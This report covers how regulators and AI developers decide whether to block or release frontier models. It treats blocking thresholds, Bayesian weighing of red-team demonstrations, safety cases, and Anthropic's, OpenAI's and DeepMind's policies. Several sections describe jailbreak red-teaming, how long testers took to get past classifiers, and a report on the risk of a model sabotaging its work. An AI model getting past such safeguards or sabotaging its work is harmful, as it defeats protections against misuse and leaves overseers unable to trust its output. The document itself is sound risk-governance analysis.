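In 1968 the legal scholar John Kaplan proposed the same formula for trials. If convicting an innocent person is nine times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, the threshold for conviction is 90 percent. With AI models, a false release may be worse than a false block. If it is 24 times as bad, then *B* = 1, *H* = 24 and the threshold for blocking is 1/25, or 4 percent. The official should then block a model even if it is 95 percent likely to be harmless.

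Kaplan's critics objected that he counted the losses from mistakes but not the benefits of correct decisions. Defining the losses broadly solves this. *B* should include everything lost by blocking a harmless model, such as the software fixes defenders would have made with it. *H* should be the harm a dangerous model would do minus any good it would do.

A threshold of 4 percent applies to a different question from the legal standards of proof, though it looks very low beside them. A court usually decides whether something happened, while the official estimates what might happen. An official can apply both. They might first require it to be more likely than not that a tester's recording is genuine and that the bypass works, and then ask whether those facts raise the chance of serious harm above 4 percent.

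### How much a demonstration should change the official's mind

Bayes' rule gives the new probability after a piece of evidence:

odds after the evidence = odds before it × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the model is dangerous than if it is not. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 models like Heron, the invented model, are dangerous. The official starts with a probability of 2 percent, which is below the threshold. Testers then get Heron to write a working exploit that 90 percent of dangerous models could write, but only 30 percent of harmless ones, so the likelihood ratio is 3. Among the 1,000 models, 18 dangerous ones and 294 harmless ones could write the exploit. The probability that Heron is dangerous therefore rises to 18/312, or 5.8 percent, which is above the threshold, so the official should block it.

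Now suppose the exploit is much easier, so that 96 percent of dangerous models and 80 percent of harmless ones could write it. The ratio is 1.2 and the probability rises only to 2.4 percent, so the official should release Heron. The easy test would have been more informative if Heron had failed to write the exploit, because the probability would have fallen to 0.4 percent.

The recording might look equally alarming whether the ratio is 3 or 1.2. The official can't tell which it is by studying Heron alone, because the ratio depends on how often harmless models do the same thing. The official has to give the same task to other models, ideally ones that have been on sale for some time without causing known serious harm. In the Fable dispute, officials acted before anyone had published such a comparison. Anthropic later reported that eight other models could reproduce the one exploit in Amazon's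 report, which would put the ratio for that exploit close to 1.

This method can mislead if the comparison models are themselves dangerous, because a failing that every model shares can still be harmful. Even an output with a ratio close to 1 can refute a claim the developer made about its safeguards.

A second demonstration does not always add evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two security cameras that film the same spot from a similar angle. If both show someone who looks like the suspect, the second adds nothing, because a lookalike would look the same on both. Much the same applies to two red teams that use the same jailbreak on the same kind of task. Multiplying their likelihood ratios, 3 × 3, would raise Heron's probability to 15.5 percent, when the correct figure might still be 5.8 percent.

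The starting probability matters as much as the ratio. If only 10 of every 1,000 comparable models were dangerous, the harder exploit would raise the probability to 2.9 percent, and the official should release Heron. But no single set of comparable models is correct. The set could include every frontier model, every model from the same company or only models that have crossed a capability threshold, and each choice might give a different starting probability. Lawyers call this the reference class problem, and it has no purely mathematical solution.

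### Short holds, bans and open weights

Suppose that a two-week hold on Heron would cause a loss of 0.05 on the same scale, and that two weeks of testing would catch half of all dangerous models without flagging any harmless ones. If Heron is dangerous, the hold prevents an expected loss of 12. The threshold for a hold is therefore 0.05/(0.05 + 12), or about 0.4 percent. Heron's starting probability of 2 percent is above that threshold, so on these numbers a hold for testing is worthwhile before anybody has produced a demonstration.

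The threshold is low because the official learns something during the hold. Without tests, a two-week delay would reduce the losses from the block and the harm it prevents in roughly the same proportion, so the threshold would stay near 4 percent. Similarly, a police officer needs only reasonable suspicion to stop someone briefly, because a few questions may settle the matter, but needs probable cause to make an arrest. An official who wants to extend a hold should be able to name the test that needs the extra time.

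Publishing the weights requires stronger assurance than a hosted release. Suppose the developer of a hosted model would notice serious misuse and cut it off after a quarter of the possible harm had occurred. If *H* is 24 for a hosted release, it is 96 for the weights, and the threshold falls from 4 percent to about 1 percent. Heron's starting probability of 2 percent is above that threshold, so its developer would need evidence of safety before publishing, such as a pass on a test that 90 percent of harmless models and 40 percent of dangerous ones pass. That would lower the probability to 0.9 percent. But open weights may also bring larger benefits. If they were worth four times as much to users as a hosted version, *B* would be 4 and the threshold would return to 4 percent.

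With no test results, the official in this example would allow a hosted release and refuse publication of the weights. The regulator therefore has the burden of proof for the hosted release, and the developer has it for the weights. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) similarly recommends, without the arithmetic, that assessors justify the evidence they demand by how severe an error would be, who would suffer from it, whether it would be reversible, and what the alternatives are.

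### Objections to the formula

Nobody has measured *B* or *H* for any model, so the 4 percent threshold rests on invented numbers. An official can still check whether the decision stays the same under other plausible values. With *B* at 1, both decisions about Heron stay the same for any *H* between about 17 and 40. If *H* were 50, the official would have to block every such model before testing it. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* suggests a more general check of whether the action remains justified under each credible reading of the evidence. If it does not, the formula at least shows which number the two sides disagree about.

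A more serious problem is that rare, extreme losses can dominate *H*. Suppose a dangerous model has a 99 percent chance of causing harm of 10 and a 1 percent chance of causing harm of 1,400. The average harm is about 24, more than half of it from the rare case. If the rare case had a 5 percent chance instead, the average would be about 80 and the threshold about 1.2 percent, low enough to block Heron without any demonstration. Red-team tests cannot distinguish a 1 percent chance of catastrophe from a 5 percent chance.

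Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) point out in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that even a negligible chance of human extinction seems to make the severity infinite, in which case the threshold would be zero and nobody could release anything. They recommend the British principle that a company must reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", stopping only when the effort of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. This gives the developer something definite to do, but an official could still find the remaining risk too high.

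Losses of this kind are the usual argument for the precautionary principle. Under the version adopted at the 1992 Rio conference on the environment, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. This version is compatible with the formula, which can justify blocking a model that is very likely harmless. A stricter version would forbid anything that might cause a catastrophe. Applied consistently, it would also forbid some blocks, since withholding a model from defenders might leave a hospital or power grid open to attack.

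The losses from the two errors also fall on different people. A false block deprives the developer of sales and its customers of a useful tool, while a false release might harm hospital patients who have never used the model. Adding these losses together hides who bears them. This division also explains why a company and a regulator could disagree about the same evidence. If Heron's developer bears all of *B* but only a tenth of *H*, its own threshold is 1/(1 + 2.4), or about 29 percent, so at 5.8 percent it would release a model that the regulator would block.

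Standards of proof also change how people behave. In *Burden of Proof*, Kaplow (2011) treats the choice of standard as a trade-off, because a standard that deters more harmful acts also discourages more useful ones. A low threshold for blocking would give companies a reason to build stronger safeguards, but it might also discourage them from developing useful models or inviting outside testers. The formula leaves out both effects because it treats the model and the evidence as fixed.

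Finally, the formula implies a different threshold for every model, because the consequences of a wrong decision vary. Courts apply one standard to all criminal cases, partly because every defendant has a right to equal treatment. Companies could also complain of unequal treatment if officials can choose a threshold after learning whose model is at issue, and Senator Warner raised that suspicion about Fable. A regulator could set one threshold in advance for each type of decision, such as a hold, a ban or publication of weights. This would fit some models badly, but a company would know the standard before testing began.

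### Who should have the burden

The burden of proof matters most when the evidence leaves a range of possibilities. Suppose testers can only place Heron's probability of being dangerous between 2 and 8 percent, and the threshold for blocking release is 4 percent. Heron goes on sale if the regulator has the burden of proof, but if the developer has it, Heron stays off the market until better evidence narrows the range.

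Placing the burden on the regulator protects developers from arbitrary decisions, because officials must present evidence that the developer can respond to. But the developer controls the model, the logs and most of the test results. If a model is released when the evidence is uncertain, the developer can benefit from not looking for problems. Placing the burden on the developer removes that advantage. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) finds the same reasoning behind several proposals for regulating AI, all of which assume that providers know more about their models than regulators do.

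Placing the burden of proof on the developer risks holding it to a standard it cannot meet. No company can prove that nobody will ever find a jailbreak, so requiring such proof would amount to a ban. The burden therefore makes sense only if the standard is attainable, such as showing that the probability of serious harm is below 4 percent.

A developer that fails to meet the burden of proof can face requirements short of a ban. Under the release gate in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a developer whose tests did not show acceptable safety might have to run more tests, add safeguards or train the model further.

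### The parts of a safety case

The usual way to place the burden on a developer is to require a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. British regulators began requiring them for nuclear plants in 1965, and they became common in other dangerous industries after disasters such as the 1988 fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, describe four parts:

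- The objective defines "safe enough". Their illustration is a chance of less than one in ten million per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people.
- The scope sets out the conditions under which the argument holds. A safety case for Heron on its developer's servers would not cover a release of its weights.
- The argument breaks the main claim into smaller ones that together imply it.
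- The evidence, such as test results and expert assessments, supports the smallest claims.

The reviewer assumes that the system is unsafe until the developer shows otherwise. The developer therefore has to list the tests that the model passed and explain why passing them means it is safe. For a weaker model, the developer can argue that it is unable to cause a catastrophe. Once a model crosses a capability threshold, the developer has to argue that the safeguards are good enough.

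Testing alone could never establish an objective as strict as one in ten million per year, because by the rule of three it would take about 30 million years of trouble-free operation to show it with 95 percent confidence. Most of the support has to come from the argument, so the quality of the review is very important.

Regulators could instead write specific rules, such as a list of tests that every developer must run. Buhl and colleagues prefer safety cases where experts do not know which precautions are sufficient, where rules are slow to change and where a few wealthy companies know much more than the regulator. They think most of these conditions probably hold for frontier AI. But outsiders can check compliance with rules more easily, and officials can apply rules more consistently, whereas reviewing a safety case takes time and depends heavily on the reviewer's judgement.

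### From safeguard tests to a risk estimate

Suppose that red-teamers need 40 hours to get Heron to answer a set of harmful requests. Nobody can say whether that is long enough without knowing how much time attackers would be willing to spend. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* describes this as the missing link between safeguard tests and decisions about release. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, a paper written with the institute, propose a way to supply it:

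1. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents what an attacker would need to ask.
2. Red-teamers try to get answers from the protected model. The developer records how long they take and grades each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the unprotected model would give.
3. The developer leaves the testers' accounts open, but adds time whenever it would have banned them. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks.
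4. The developer combines the results into a curve that gives the extra time needed to get any number of answers.
5. Experts estimate how many people attempt the attack each year, how long they persist and how much damage a success would do. They also estimate the chance of success after a given time, both without the model and with an unprotected version of it.
6. The developer uses the curve from the red-team tests to work out how much the safeguards reduce that chance.

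For each version of the world, the expected harm in a year is

*R* = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*,

where *a* is the number of attempts, *D* is the damage from each success, *p*(*t*) is the chance of success for someone who spends time *t*, and *f*(*t*) describes how long attackers persist. The integral is the average chance of success across all attempts. The model's uplift is *R* with the protected model minus *R* with no model.

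The safeguards enter through one equation:

*p*_protected(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*_unprotected(*r*/*Q*).

Here *r* is the number of requests, *Q* is the number the attacker would make per day without safeguards, and *E*(*r*) is the extra time spent evading the safeguards. So the attacker gets the same help as without safeguards but takes longer, and may give up first.

The following numbers are invented. They are based on the assumption that safeguards double the time an attacker needs, so an attacker would need six months with the protected model to do what takes three months with the unprotected one.

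| How long the attacker persists | Share of attempts | Success without the model | Success with the unprotected model | Success with the protected model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 50% | 0% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| 6 months | 40% | 0.1% | 2% | 0.5% |
| 12 months | 10% | 1% | 6% | 2% |
| **Average** | | **0.14%** | **1.65%** | **0.45%** |

If attackers make ten attempts a year and each success causes $1 billion of damage, the expected harm is $14 million a year without the model, $165 million with the unprotected model and $45 million with the protected one. The protected model adds $31 million a year in expected harm, compared with $151 million if the safeguards did nothing. Doubling the time attackers need removes about four fifths of the added risk, mainly because most of them give up before they succeed.

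The developer sets a limit on the added risk and does not release the model if the estimated risk is above it. After release, it keeps testing and promises to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access within a month if the risk is heading for the limit. Clymer and colleagues simulated the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak. The simulated attackers needed months to carry out an attack, so the risk took three months to exceed the limit and a one-month response was fast enough.

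Responding within a month would be far too slow for some kinds of hacking. At its fastest, GPT-6.2 Astra took over AISI's hardened practice network in less than five and a half hours, and an attacker could finish many such attacks before the developer responded. Clymer and colleagues leave fast-moving threats as an open problem and warn that the method works poorly when a few answers can cause serious harm.

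The method covers only novices, defined as people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. It also assumes that attackers ask the same questions in the same order however much the safeguards slow them down. If evading the safeguards took long enough, the equation could give a protected model negative uplift, because it assumes that attackers keep using the model even when they would do better without it. A cautious developer would treat a negative result as zero.

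Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. A developer can choose pessimistic values, but Clymer and colleagues warn that too much pessimism would produce false alarms. The method also does not determine where the limit should be. A limit based on risk alone would be the same for a model that helps thousands of hospitals as for one that helps nobody, so an official would still have to compare the $31 million with what would be lost by blocking release.

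### Criticism of safety cases

In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The official review by Charles Haddon-Cave called the aircraft's safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and found that it had missed the main dangers (quoted in Hawkins, 2025, *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*).

The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* cites the review as evidence that safety cases had created a "culture of paper safety". But Haddon-Cave concluded that a carefully prepared safety case would have prevented the crash. The crash is therefore good evidence that a bad safety case can give false reassurance, but not that regulators should abandon safety cases.

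Nancy Leveson, a prominent critic of safety cases, thinks the format predictably produces bad ones. People who set out to argue that a system is safe look for evidence that it is, often after engineers have finished the design, and the document becomes an end in itself. She has also claimed that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have much higher accident rates. Wilkinson, in a review of *The use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, calls this a bold statement. Those accident rates are weak evidence against safety cases, because offshore drilling is dangerous under any system of regulation.

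Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who work in the field, concede in *Safety Cases* that almost nobody has tested whether safety cases improve safety more than other uses of the same money. They add that the same is true of most safety methods, because their effects are very hard to measure. The obstacles they list for safety cases include data that nobody can share and a lack of controlled studies.

Safety cases for AI may repeat the worst faults of older safety cases. Feakins and colleagues object that AI researchers mostly use them to justify a release once the model exists. Engineers judge an aircraft's safety by the decisions made throughout its design as well as by its performance in testing. By the same reasoning, a developer's safety case should cover choices such as what to leave out of the training data. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* notes that companies often use their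 most advanced systems internally first, so a safety case prepared for a public launch may also come after the system is already in use.

Greenblatt, in *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, agrees that developers should have the burden of proof but expects that asking for safety cases will mostly produce bad ones. Researchers would feel pressure to make the company look good, and the company probably wouldn't stop if the argument failed. He would instead have companies publish risk reports that collect the strongest evidence for and against danger, and have independent experts review them. He acknowledges the main objection, which is that a report finding "no compelling evidence" of risk sounds like permission to proceed, whereas a failed safety case sounds like a reason to stop.

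Greenblatt's objection is strongest where no regulator can refuse a safety case. Where one can, a poor argument has consequences for the company, but even then companies may be unable to make good arguments for the most capable systems. *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases* points out that a convincing safety case would have to cover model theft, misaligned goals and abuse by the company's own staff, as well as jailbreaks.

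Hawkins would keep safety cases but change how people write them. For each new claim, the author would look for evidence that it is false and for reasons the supporting evidence might not support it, and an independent reviewer would then check the work. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) tried something similar on a coding agent, recording claims alongside "defeaters", or facts that would undo them. That trial concerned a decision about whether to fund further work, so the safety case came early enough to influence the system. A red-team demonstration fits this approach as a defeater for a particular claim.

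### Drugs, aircraft and recalls

Other industries also have to decide when to keep a product off the market. US law divides the burden differently for each.

| Product | Before sale | Removing or restricting it later |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs | The manufacturer must show that the drug is safe and effective | The regulator needs evidence that the drug is unsafe or "not shown to be safe" |
| Aircraft | The manufacturer must show that the design meets detailed safety rules | The regulator must find an unsafe condition that is likely to exist or develop in other aircraft of the same design |
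| Consumer products | Most need no approval | The regulator must show a "substantial product hazard" |

Drug law puts the heaviest burden on the manufacturer. Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the Food and Drug Administration must refuse a drug if the tests do not show that it is safe. The manufacturer must also provide "substantial evidence" from "adequate and well-controlled investigations" that the drug works. The agency normally has to give notice and offer a hearing before withdrawing approval, but the health secretary can suspend approval immediately if there is an "imminent hazard to the public health". A similar arrangement could let officials suspend a hosted model quickly and hear the developer's objections soon afterwards.

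The comparison with drug approval fails because drug trials measure a benefit, while uplift studies measure a harm. A manufacturer that runs too small a trial will probably fail to get approval, but a developer that runs too small an uplift study will probably find nothing and appear to pass. Copying drug law unchanged would therefore reward weak studies. A regulator could avoid this by requiring the developer to rule out a specified amount of uplift. Drugs also have stated uses and doses, and the main risk is to the patient who takes them, whereas a general-purpose model has countless uses and the victims of misuse are usually other people.

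The Federal Aviation Administration can respond to a fault in an aircraft type already in service by issuing an airworthiness directive, a legally binding order that typically requires inspections or repairs by a deadline. It must first find that "an unsafe condition exists" in the product and that the condition is likely to exist or develop in others of the same design. A single cracked part can therefore lead to action on a whole fleet, but only if other aircraft of that design are likely to have the same problem. For an AI model the second finding is easy, because every copy has the same weights. The official deciding on release would still need to check that the version the testers broke had the same safeguards as the one customers use.

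The first finding is hard to apply to AI models, because if any jailbreak counted as an unsafe condition, the regulator could issue a directive against almost every model. Unlike aircraft parts, models also face attackers who search for new ways to make them fail. And airlines generally want to make the repair, whereas someone using an open-weight model for an attack would ignore it.

Aviation may be more useful as a model for preparing evidence. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) notes that aircraft makers produce the evidence for certification while they build the system, and recommends that AI developers decide beforehand what evidence will show compliance and what will make it sufficient. The paper would also put the burden on deployers to show that a system's approval is still valid. This would suit hosted models, whose safeguards and users keep changing after release.

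In product recalls, the regulator bears most of the burden of proof. Under the Consumer Product Safety Act, a company must promptly report information that reasonably supports the conclusion that its product has a dangerous defect. To force a recall, the Consumer Product Safety Commission must prove its case at a hearing, normally by a preponderance of the evidence. The duty to report therefore requires much less evidence than a forced recall. A similar rule for AI would require developers to report a serious jailbreak long before anyone could prove that it justified withdrawing the model.

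In a 1975 car recall case about General Motors wheels, a federal appeals court held that the government could establish a defect by showing a significant number of failures, including failures caused by abuse that the manufacturer should have foreseen. On that reasoning, a developer could not excuse a failure just because the user had jailbroken the model, since jailbreaks are foreseeable. But a single demonstration would usually not be enough to establish a defect.

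Counting failures works for wheels because each accident harms a few people and the government can act before there are many more. It would work poorly for a model that might help someone start an epidemic, because the first failure could be the catastrophe. Recalls also depend on owners returning the product. A developer can withdraw a hosted model without its users' cooperation, but nobody can make an attacker return a copy of the weights.

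## What company policies and laws now ask for

US law has no approval process for AI models like the one for drugs. Most of the tests that decide a release come from developers' own policies. The European Union and California have made part of this compulsory, mainly by requiring large developers to write such policies and follow them.

### Three company policies

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each name capability thresholds in advance and promise stronger safeguards for models that reach them. The table compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* version 3.0 (September 2025). METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes the main passages of the OpenAI and Google DeepMind frameworks.

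| Company | Example of what triggers action | Who decides | When the evidence is inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The model could significantly help people with basic technical training make a chemical or biological weapon capable of catastrophic damage | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | No fixed rule; Anthropic has so far applied the stronger protections for such weapons |
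| OpenAI | The model gives novices meaningful help, beyond the tools of 2021, in making a known biological or chemical threat | OpenAI's leadership, advised by an internal Safety Advisory Group | OpenAI has taken precautions before settling the question, as with GPT-6 Astra |
| Google DeepMind | The model helps attackers with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Google's internal governance bodies | An early-warning alert, set below the threshold, starts preparations |

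OpenAI defines two levels of dangerous capability. A model is "High" if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing it. A model is "Critical" if it creates a meaningful risk of an unprecedented kind of threat, and OpenAI must have safeguards even while developing it. In both cases the safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but OpenAI gives no number for what is sufficient. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision and can reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations, while a board committee oversees the process. If a tester breaks a High model's safeguards, the leadership therefore has a reason to delay release, but it still judges whether the remaining risk is small enough.

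OpenAI has since added a separate document for legal compliance, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. It covers models that fall under particular laws, based partly on thresholds for the computing power used in training. The Preparedness Framework does not depend on those thresholds and may define catastrophic risk differently, so the same red-team finding could matter under one document and not the other.

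Google DeepMind's early-warning alerts are meant to go off before a model reaches the threshold at which it becomes dangerous. In 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro set off the alert for hacking. Google judged that a revised version might reach the threshold within months, so it sped up its work on safeguards and began preparing a response plan. This is a sensible way to use evidence that falls short of proof, since safeguards take time to build. Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025), in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, welcomed Google's openness but objected that the company alone had decided where to put the threshold, whether the model had crossed it and what to do next.

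### How Anthropic decided on Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 is a detailed example of a company acting on inconclusive evidence about whether a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic grouped its protections into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). All its earlier models had ASL-2 protections, which included training to refuse dangerous requests. ASL-3 added defences against sophisticated non-state attackers.

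A model reached the ASL-3 threshold if it could significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and deploy them. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections* explains that the company had to apply ASL-3 if a model reached this threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that the model was far enough below it. The company therefore had the burden of showing that a model was not dangerous.

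Most of the tests were "rule-out" evaluations. A dangerous model should pass these, so failing one shows that a model is below the threshold. "Rule-in" evaluations aim to show that a model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic considers these much harder to run because they typically need trials with people.

In its uplift trial, Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans with a detailed marking scheme.

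| Group | Average score | Score relative to control |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13 | 1 |
| With Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11 | 1.70 |
| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13 | 2.53 |

Anthropic's threat analysis considered the risk acceptable at a ratio of up to 2.8 and the added risk significant at 5 or more. Opus 4's ratio was 2.53, which Anthropic considered too close to the 2.8 limit to rule out ASL-3. That was reasonable with so few participants. If the control group had averaged 22 percent instead of 25, the ratio would have been 2.86, just over the limit.

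The upper limit, five times the control group's score, was a poor fit for the trial. The control group scored 25 percent, so the limit was 125 percent, which no model could have reached. Anthropic gave an alternative limit, a "raw uplift" of 0.8. If that meant 80 percentage points above the control group, it was also impossible to reach, because it would have required a score of 105 percent. If the limits are read this way, the trial could cast doubt on the model's safety but could not have shown that the model was over the threshold.

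The other evidence was mixed. On two long virology tasks, Anthropic treated scores below 50 percent as ruling out ASL-3 and scores above 80 percent as ruling it in. Opus 4 scored 83 percent on one and 72 percent on the other. Deloitte's specialists found substantially higher risk in some parts of acquiring a weapon, though the model still made errors that would have stopped many attackers. Every participant in the uplift trial also made critical errors. On 33 questions about biological weapons, Opus 4 beat experts on 17, one fewer than the previous model and far below the threshold of 27.

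Anthropic released Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections without deciding whether the model needed them, and reserved the right to remove them if further tests showed it did not. It released Sonnet 4, which had done less well in the trial, with ASL-2 protections. Anthropic thus responded to inconclusive evidence by adding classifiers and tighter security instead of delaying the release. It could do this because it had expected the problem since its previous model and had already developed the protections.

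### Were the safeguards good enough?

Anthropic also had to show that the new protections were adequate. It concluded in its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) that it could not reliably quantify the risk. It instead aimed to identify the most likely ways the model could help someone make such a weapon and put significant obstacles in their way. It acknowledged that its policy could support stricter readings, such as a requirement to guard against every path to harm, but rejected them as disproportionate.

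The main evidence about jailbreaks came from a public challenge against an earlier version of the classifiers. Of the 339 people who got past them on the first of eight questions, four did so on all eight. Those four needed about 50 hours on average, and none took less than an estimated 33. The challenge was about chemical weapons, while the main concern with Opus 4 was biology, and the classifiers Anthropic planned to deploy were smaller than the ones in the challenge. Anthropic also tested the launch classifiers by applying known jailbreak methods to 25 harmful biology questions. The classifiers blocked 99.7 percent of about 10,000 attempts.

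Anthropic estimated that a publicly known, highly effective universal jailbreak of these defences would exist on at most 10 to 20% of days. It thought this tolerable because it expected an untrained attacker to need dozens of answers over weeks or months, and it could fix most jailbreaks within days. An attacker who needed only one afternoon of help could wait for a day when a jailbreak was available. Anthropic acknowledged that its protection was weaker against such attackers, whom it considered less likely.

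An outside tester can measure whether Anthropic meets this standard. Finding that effective universal jailbreaks had been public for half the year would refute Anthropic's claim, but finding a single one would not. Few other company commitments are specific enough for a tester to refute.

### What Anthropic changed in 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), in force when Opus 4 came out, committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced it with the current policy, which turned most of the firm requirements into recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic now publishes its own safety goals in a "roadmap" and promises to grade its progress on them, but they are not hard commitments.

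*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal commentary on Anthropic's policy change, predicted that some people would be upset. It also pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. Even so, a company that has to rewrite its policy in public before breaking a promise faces more scrutiny than one that never made the promise.

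Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months, in which it must explain why the benefits of its models justify the risks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report and decide what to develop and deploy. Anthropic also stopped listing the exact controls that each future level of ability would require, and instead asks for a strong argument that the risk is contained, similar to a safety case. This leaves room for new kinds of evidence, but outsiders can no longer check a list to see whether the company has done what it said.

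In one firm commitment, Anthropic says it will delay development and release if it has or will soon have a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay would last until Anthropic can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic judges both the risk and the size of its lead, and the commitment ends if it no longer believes the lead is significant.

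A model counts as highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the threshold for automating AI research. One way to cross it is to double the pace of AI progress, fitting two years of normal progress into one. If a normal year brought a ninefold increase in the resources and efficiency behind a model, doubling the pace would bring an 81-fold increase in the same time. Automation must also plausibly account for much of the acceleration.

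In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the earlier version of this threshold, but added that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than the company would like (Anthropic, 2026). It responded by publishing a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work. With Opus 4, by contrast, similar doubt about biological weapons had led Anthropic to strengthen protections.

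METR, an outside reviewer, then questioned Anthropic's judgement on the newer threshold. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the mid-July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Five days later, on November 10, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026) notes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that a system card dated the day before had concluded, with some uncertainty, that Anthropic's newest model did not meet the threshold.

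Both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the company's direction. But the extra obligations, such as mandatory outside review of a heavily redacted risk report, apply to reports on highly capable models. If Anthropic can meet the threshold without any single model meeting it, outsiders can't easily tell whether those obligations have begun.

### How twelve policies scored

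*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' policies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. A company that matched the best policy on each criterion would have scored 51 percent, so most could have improved a lot by adopting what their competitors already did.

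Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them, and promised only that they "may consider" important steps such as pausing development. A tester with a working jailbreak can't use such a policy to show that a release should stop. Oversight was also weak. Only Anthropic described a role similar to a chief risk officer, and seven companies scored zero on internal audit.

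The scores measure companies' written policies, not their practices, so a cautious company with a vague policy would score badly. The benchmark also builds on a framework that one of the study's co-authors developed, and other experts might weight the criteria differently. Anthropic's score predates the February 2026 rewrite of its policy, which weakened some commitments and added others, such as the risk reports.

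### The European Union

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". Any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations is presumed to pose such risk. Article 55 requires these providers to evaluate their models, including by adversarial testing, and to assess and reduce the risks. The Act does not set a test score at which a provider must hold back a model.

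A Code of Practice published in July 2025 provides much of the detail. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the Act, and those that don't sign must show compliance another way. Under the Code's Safety and Security chapter, signatories must define measurable levels of risk based on what a model can do, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. They must then explain why they consider a given level acceptable. They may go ahead only if they judge the risks acceptable. Otherwise, they must take steps such as adding safeguards, restricting the model or withdrawing it.

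The chapter deals with inconclusive evidence by requiring a safety margin, in case tests missed some of the model's abilities or attackers get around its safeguards. A company that took this seriously would compare its limit with the top of an uplift trial's confidence interval, not with the average result. But the company chooses both the limit and the margin, though the EU's AI Office may question those choices later.

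The chapter also requires tests by qualified independent evaluators, in addition to the company's own. A company can go without independent tests if it has searched early enough and found nobody suitable, but it must then count their absence as a source of uncertainty. Testers must try as hard to draw out a model's abilities as a realistic attacker would, so a company cannot rely on a test that ended with a refusal.

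A company can skip the independent tests if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than one already judged safe. The older model must have completed the full assessment or been on the market before the Code came out, and the company must know enough about it to make the comparison. The company must also expect the new model to introduce no materially different ways of causing harm, find that it scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, and know of no change likely to make it riskier.

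For example, a developer could use this route for a smaller, cheaper version of Heron with the same safeguards. The developer could not use it for a version that scored higher on hacking, even if a competitor's model scored higher still and had never passed an assessment. This avoids most of the gradual rise in risk that comes from comparing each model with the latest one on the market, because the new model must not exceed the old one by more than a negligible margin. The main weakness is that benchmark scores do not show which model is easier to use for an attack.

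Companies can release a model without the European Commission's permission. They submit a report on the model, and the Commission can act if it finds a problem. Since August 2, 2026, it has had the power to evaluate models itself, restrict their access to the market and fine providers. The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026) that the maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

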